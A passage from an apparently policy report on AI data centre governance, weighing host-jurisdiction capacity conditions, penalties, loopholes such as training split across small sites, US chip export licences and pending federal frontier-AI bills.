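The chance of detection differs between conditions. Suppose a developer releases a model without the required three-week test and gains $58 million, as in the earlier example. The agency would almost certainly notice, because no evaluator would have sent it a report. A penalty slightly above $58 million would therefore be enough, but the penalty for a hidden security breach worth the same amount would have to exceed $230 million. Because the developer keeps the gain from skipping a test, the penalty should be in the developer's own agreement with the host, rather than taken from a bond posted by the operator, which would punish the wrong company.

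Heavy penalties can discourage honest reporting. A company that discovers an accidental breach will compare the penalty for admitting it with the $20 million it expects to lose on average by keeping quiet. The host should set the penalty for a promptly reported breach far below that. Courts in many common-law countries also refuse to enforce contractual payments that are out of proportion to the interest they protect. A fine set by statute avoids that problem, so a host with lawmaking powers may not want to rely on the contract alone.

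### Projects that fall outside the conditions

Penalties affect only the sites that the conditions cover, and a developer can avoid those sites without leaving the host jurisdiction. The simplest way is to build below the size threshold. Under BC Hydro's rules, a company could open five separate 9 MW sites, or 45 MW in total, without having to compete. To prevent this, a host could add up all the capacity that one company controls or one tenant uses across the jurisdiction. Officials would then have to trace ownership through subsidiaries, and some hospitals and universities would exceed the threshold. A short registration form for small sites, with full duties only for covered models, would keep costs down for these institutions.

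Conditions are harder to apply to older sites, because their owners invested under other rules. Canadian provinces vary in how they handle this. Alberta's proposed limits on building near homes and on farmland would exempt some projects already underway (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*), but New Brunswick's new requirements also apply to projects under review (Kervin, 2026, *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*). Ontario goes furthest, proposing that existing as well as new data centres pay the full cost of their electricity and of the infrastructure that supplies it (Kervin, 2026, *Ontario proposes its highest power rate for data centres*).

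An electricity charge is much easier to apply to an old building than a security standard, which may require new walls and separate networks. A host could impose incident reporting on existing sites at once and apply the security standard only when an operator asks for more power or replaces most of its chips. Some old sites would then stay exempt from the standard for years. A fixed deadline would cover them sooner, but the government might have to pay compensation or defend the rule in court.

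A company that generates its own electricity needs nothing from the utility. In Alberta, Synapse Real Estate Corp. is planning a data centre complex with 1.4 GW of gas-fired generation, according to The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026). A site using all of that power would match Saline and could handle the largest training run discussed earlier. To cover such a site, the host would have to attach the conditions to a building permit or a general data centre licence, which would probably require a new law and another authority's cooperation. It would also remove an advantage of private generation, which can spare the grid a very large load.

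Subletting can put a site in the hands of a company that the host never assessed. Something similar happened to Oakland's franchise. TelePrompTer, a large cable company that had bid $5.95 and lost, agreed to finance Focus in return for an option to buy 80% of it for $8,000. A data centre host should require its approval for changes of control and for any tenant above about 1 MW, including one that rents from another tenant. This would slow leasing, and at $2 million a day for a full site, delays soon become expensive. The agency could publish a list of companies it has already checked, so that only unfamiliar tenants have to wait.

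An operator may also change what a site does after the award, for example by training new models at a site that began by running finished ones. A rule about changes in use, like BC Hydro's, is difficult to enforce because the same chips can serve customers by day and train models at night. The host could instead base the duty on what the installed equipment can do. This would be easier to check because an inspector can count the equipment, but it would burden some sites that never train a large model.

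### Training spread over several sites

Setting a threshold for each site assumes that a developer needs a large site to train a large model. Five sites of 10 MW hold as many chips as one site of 50 MW and could train the same model just as quickly if the network between them caused no delay. How close they could come to that speed depends on how often they must exchange results.

Suppose the sites are training a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each. One full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits per second. If the sites exchange results after every 10 seconds of calculation, their chips spend 80% of the time waiting. If they work separately for 100 of these 10-second steps before exchanging, waiting falls to about 4% of the time, but the developer then has to keep the separate copies of the model from drifting too far apart.

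Research has made this much more practical. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard and colleagues, 2025) reports training models with billions of parameters this way. Exchanging part of the model at a time, letting the chips keep calculating during the exchange, and compressing the data cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold, with similar model quality. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained together over ordinary internet connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is roughly a twentieth of the sample terms' threshold for a covered model.

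Large companies can link their data centres with dedicated fibre instead of relying on ordinary internet connections. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta this way so that they could work on the same training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) concluded that a company could spread a 10 GW run over about two dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute, because sites can spend much of their time generating and scoring answers independently. Prime Intellect, a distributed training company, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025.

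A well-funded developer could therefore probably use several modest sites for frontier training, though it would need extra engineering and expensive network links. A host can partly close this loophole by counting a model's total operations, wherever they take place, and by applying the developer's duties if any part of the training happens at a covered site. The sample terms already define a covered model by its total operations, but they should explicitly include partial training.

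This rule relies on the developer's records, since the host can't measure computing in another country. An operator could report unusually large private connections between data centres, but banks and cloud companies also use these for backups and ordinary traffic. Hosts could agree to compare declarations. If all the sites are in the same jurisdiction and each is small enough to be exempt, only a rule that binds the developer directly will cover them.

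### When the regulator is the weak point

The economist Arthur Pigou warned in 1932 that public authorities are "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption". Crocker and Masten quote him to argue that an imperfect contract shouldn't be compared with an ideal regulator. Oakland's staff, for example, couldn't judge whether the cable signal met the technical standard, so the city hired a consultant for $10,750, which Focus agreed to pay.

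An AI agency could hire outside experts in the same way, but it needs a few staff of its own who can choose them and understand their reports. Neighbouring hosts could share such a team. Fees from operators would fund the team more reliably than an annual budget that a future government might cut, provided the agency sets the fee and a company can't reduce it by complaining.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. Williamson points out that officials who chose a winner don't like to admit they chose badly, so they prefer a compromise to a cancellation. If companies expect to renegotiate, those with the best political connections can make the most generous bids. The worst cases involve crime, as when TelePrompTer's former chief executive, Irving Kahn, was convicted of bribery and perjury over the cable franchise in Johnstown, Pennsylvania.

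A host can reduce the pressure by giving enforcement to a body that didn't run the competition, and by making a minimum penalty automatic. Officials could still waive the penalty, but only if they published their reasons. This would be somewhat harsh on companies that made an honest mistake, and would cause some delay while officials write their reasons.

### Review clauses and investors

A 20-year lease will outlast several generations of chips. As chips and algorithms improve, a threshold that seems sensible when the lease is signed may cover almost no tenants, or nearly all of them, ten years later.

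American cities had this problem in the nineteenth century, when they gave gas, water and streetcar companies franchises of 20 to 30 years, and sometimes 50. Crocker and Masten describe research by George Priest, who found that the contracts adapted badly to new conditions. Cities tried more detailed contracts, and when those also failed, they turned to general duties that council committees or arbitrators could adjust.

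Investors worry that a host will use such flexibility against them. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone companies in several countries and found that private investment lasted only where laws and courts restrained the regulator. Where those restraints were weak, a licence with firm terms attracted more investment than a regulator with discretion. A host without a long record of treating investors fairly may therefore have to promise more in the contract.

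Uncertainty can cost as much as a safety measure. At the Saline project's cost per megawatt, a 50 MW data centre would cost about $570 million. If lenders and owners wanted a return one percentage point higher because the host could change the terms freely, the project would cost an extra $5.7 million a year. That is slightly more than the earlier estimate for round-the-clock guards at SL3.

A scheduled review with limits is a reasonable compromise. For example, the agency could review the terms every four years, roughly when operators replace chips, and change only the compute threshold, the required security measures and the testing methods. The contract could cap the added cost at 1% of the site's revenue, or about $7.5 million a year for the H100 site. If the agency needed more than that, it would have to lower the electricity premium or let the operator leave and keep its bond. It could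 act sooner against an urgent threat, subject to quick arbitration. The drawback of the cap is that an attacker's abilities may grow faster than the budget for stopping them, but without a cap, bidders would assume the worst and offer less safety at the start.

A host could instead keep leases short and hold a new competition every few years. Richard Posner, a legal scholar, proposed this for cable television. Under his plan, a new winner would have the right to buy the old one's equipment at its original cost less depreciation. Williamson objected that the two companies would fight over the valuation and that the existing staff's experience would favour the incumbent. The seven replacements among 3,516 communities suggest he was right that challengers would seldom win.

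Short terms might work better for data centres if the host owned the building and the grid connection. It could then lease them for five or six years at a time, and a departing tenant would take its chips away or sell them. Williamson suggested a similar division for local airlines, with the government owning the terminals and companies supplying the aircraft. Each new lease could contain up-to-date safety terms without changing existing contracts. But the host would have to finance a building worth several hundred million dollars and might have no tenant in a slump.

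## Chip export licences and general AI law as alternatives

A host's conditions apply only to the sites it awards. The United States can impose conditions more widely, because nearly every large data centre abroad needs American-designed chips and the US government can attach terms to their export. A legislature can also put duties directly on developers, wherever they train their models.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

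A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI diffusion rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. It also controlled exports of certain closed model weights, which developers keep private (BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025)).

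BIS placed few limits on 18 close allies and allowed almost nothing to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most countries fell in between, including Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For these, BIS mainly capped the number of chips companies could deploy in each country, as Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. The basic allowance was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. On the earlier assumptions, that would fill about 88 MW of data centre capacity, less than half of what Singapore awarded in August 2026.

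A data centre operator could avoid the cap by gaining approved status. A company with its headquarters in the United States or an allied country could apply for universal approval if it met high security standards. It could then build in many countries, but could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. Companies from most other countries could apply for approval in one country at a time, with a separate limit.

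This worked like an eligibility condition without a competition, since any operator that met the standard could qualify. Qualifying was valuable because the alternative was a share of a small national allowance. An operator that disliked the terms would have gained nothing by moving to another country in the middle group, because the same cap applied there. A host country acting alone lacks this advantage because its conditions don't apply elsewhere.

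Operators never had to comply with the diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Like Executive Order 14141, the rule ended too early to show whether companies would have met its security standards.

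### Chip sales to the Gulf

The administration turned to individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. The department made approval conditional on security and reporting requirements but didn't list them in its announcement, so outsiders had no standard to check the companies against.

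Eight months later it removed the licence requirement for much of the Emirates' AI industry, so the Emirati government and approved companies can now obtain advanced chips without one (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies operating in the Emirates, such as Amazon and xAI. The department's stated reasons included the Emirates' help against Iran, their trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investment there.

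The department also promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the national security risks. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls it unclear what the United States got in return.

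No public audit or compliance report on G42 or Humain could be found as of early December 2026. BIS may have private evidence that G42 met its conditions, and approved companies may still have duties. But the reasons Freifeld reports for easing the controls concern diplomacy and trade, not a good security record. The July change applied only to the Emirates, so Humain presumably still needs licences.

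### New licences in Southeast Asia, and smuggling

The November 2026 rule on renting out computing power, described earlier, also affects hosts directly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a licence.

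The operators or tenants of Singapore's four new sites will therefore probably need American permission for their chips, and so will their rivals in Johor and Batam. If BIS added a security standard to those licences, companies would face it on both sides of the border, without using up any of Singapore's location rent. Developers could still go to the Emirates, where controls are now looser, or train in the United States, where no export licence applies. But for now the rule is mainly meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and a poorly guarded data centre with no Chinese customers might easily comply.

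Smuggling cases show that chip export controls depend heavily on what buyers say. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

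The allegations about the company Megaspeed involve far more money. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, denied knowing of any diversion through Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed.

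The host government has evidence for detecting smuggling that an exporting government lacks, because a grid connection stays in place even if the chips are moved. Suppose a buyer spends $12 billion on GB300s at an assumed $50,000 each, including a share of the server. The 240,000 chips would draw about 600 MW when running, so a utility could say whether the declared sites used close to that much power. Low power use wouldn't prove smuggling, because chips can sit in storage for months, but it would justify an inspection.

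These cases concern where the chips went. They do not show whether approved operators guard model weights properly, which a host with a security condition would need to know.

### Laws that apply to developers directly

A statute can attach duties to selling or using a model in a country, regardless of where the developer trained it. A company that trained a model in Johor and sold it to Americans would have the same duties as one that trained in Ohio. The EU's reporting duties already work this way.

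A 2025 US Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, shows how strict such a law could be. Developers of the most advanced models would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They couldn't release a covered model in US commerce, even free of charge, without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, which Biometric Update expects to hurt even the largest companies. But a model that brings in $1 billion a year, as in the earlier example, earns about $2.7 million a day, so a developer that paid only the minimum would still earn more from the model than it paid in fines. The law's effect would therefore depend on larger fines or a court order to withdraw the model.

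By December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. The government could also require limits on how fast a developer's models improve.
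- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. Its sponsors also want incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If Congress passed the Act, a host would have much less reason to negotiate its own evaluation access, because government evaluators would have deeper access than any host is likely to get.

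A general AI law may take a long time to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would take effect around the end of 2028.

An American state that wants to attach conditions to its own sites also has to consider whether Congress will override them. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws specifically regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought this clause made it harmful overall. The clause might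 have stopped a state from requiring evaluations, though probably not from requiring guards and locks. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

The White House has a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company could later dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

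### How the three levers compare

| | Capacity conditions | Chip export licences | General AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The operator, and others through contracts | Exporters and data centres, with checks on customers | The developer |
| Sites covered | Those the host awards | Foreign sites that need American chips, unless exempt | All, if the law applies to sale or use |
| Speed of adoption | Months to write, often years until the site opens | Weeks or months | Usually years |
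| After a change of government | Signed terms remain, but officials may stop enforcing them | Easy to withdraw | Hard to repeal |
| Ways to avoid it | Use an exempt site or another country | Smuggling, false declarations, non-American chips | Stay below the threshold or out of the market |
| Use for a small country | Good if its sites are scarce | Almost none | Limited if its market is small |

Export rules are the quickest to impose because the US government can sometimes skip public consultation, as it did in November. They are also the least durable. The diffusion rule lasted four months, and the same administration that set the conditions for G42 removed the company's licence requirement eight months later. Undoing a statute usually takes another vote in the legislature, though a government that opposes the law can still cut the regulator's budget.

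For a small country, general AI law has a weakness similar to that of a capacity condition. A developer complies with the law if access to the market is worth more than the cost of compliance, much as it accepts a host's terms if they cost less than the location rent. The United States and the EU can therefore ask for a great deal, while a country of six million people can ask for less unless a larger market already requires the same thing.

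### Whether capacity conditions are worth having

Supporters can point out that a host government has much less bargaining power once it has awarded a site, so if it waits for Congress, it may lose its chance to set conditions on any site it awards in the meantime. The host can write its own terms in a few months, and the bids will show what those terms cost. Even if a national law follows, the host will have staff who know how to read an audit.

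If other sites take as long to open as DayOne's in Singapore, tender terms written now might not apply to any training until 2029. Most of the SAFE AI Act would be in effect by then if Congress passed it by mid-2027. A host could make a developer's duties begin when the award is signed, so that they cover models the developer trains elsewhere before the site opens, but few developers would accept that for 50 MW.

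Critics can argue that capacity conditions duplicate better law. A statute covers the old data centres and small sites that a competition leaves out, and it binds the company that controls the model. If ten hosts each required a slightly different audit, developers would spend a lot of time on them for little extra safety. This argument is strongest for evaluation access, since moving a model to another data centre doesn't make it safer or more dangerous.

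The case for relying on existing law is weaker where that law requires very little. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California's law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a policy admitting that it does almost nothing about a risk, or abandon a commitment by publishing a new version. A host that required SL3 would demand much more. Laws on developers also tend to leave out the colocation operator, whose guards and locks are what a host can most easily inspect. For these operators, the better alternative may be the host's own general law, such as Singapore's security licence, which covers both old and new sites.

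The most damaging objection is that the conditions may cost the host money without changing what any developer does. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire auditors without being offered a grid connection. A developer that already admits evaluators can sign the host's terms without changing its practices, and one that won't admit them can rent space elsewhere. At the electricity price assumed earlier, the host of a 50 MW site loses about $2.6 million a year for every 10 percentage points of premium it gives up, and it also has to pay for enforcement.

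No host has tried the conditions, so this objection is untested. It is hard to answer for evaluation access at a small site, where a host can probably only keep a voluntary arrangement from lapsing. It is easier to answer for site security, because an operator must change its own building to win the award. That change protects whichever developers later move in, although the condition adds nothing if their contracts would have required the same security anyway.

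### Using the levers together

A host can avoid much of the duplication by requiring bidders to meet an existing standard instead of writing its own. An operator could then use one audit for several hosts, and the hosts wouldn't need experts to draft the measures. But the standard has to contain real requirements. If a tender's only safety condition were compliance with California's law, a developer could meet it with the kind of empty policy that ARI describes.

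The standard may also disappear. If a host had required bidders in February 2025 to obtain one of the diffusion rule's new approvals, by May nobody could have qualified. A safer contract would name a dated version of the standard and keep that version binding even if its issuer withdraws it.

The host can also suspend award terms that a later law makes redundant. For example, it could suspend its evaluation term for any developer that passes an equally thorough test under the SAFE AI Act, and restore the term if a future Congress repeals the act. The developer would avoid a second test, and the host would keep some protection against a change of government in Washington.

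The diffusion rule would have doubled the chip allowance, to about 100,000 H100s, for countries whose governments signed security agreements with the United States. A host in Southeast Asia could propose a similar exchange now, sharing inspection results and electricity readings with BIS in return for quicker licences. Opening the 50 MW example site a month sooner would be worth as much as a full year of its location rent. The host could then offer bidders quicker licences in exchange for better security, though this offer would depend on a US policy that has changed several times in two years.
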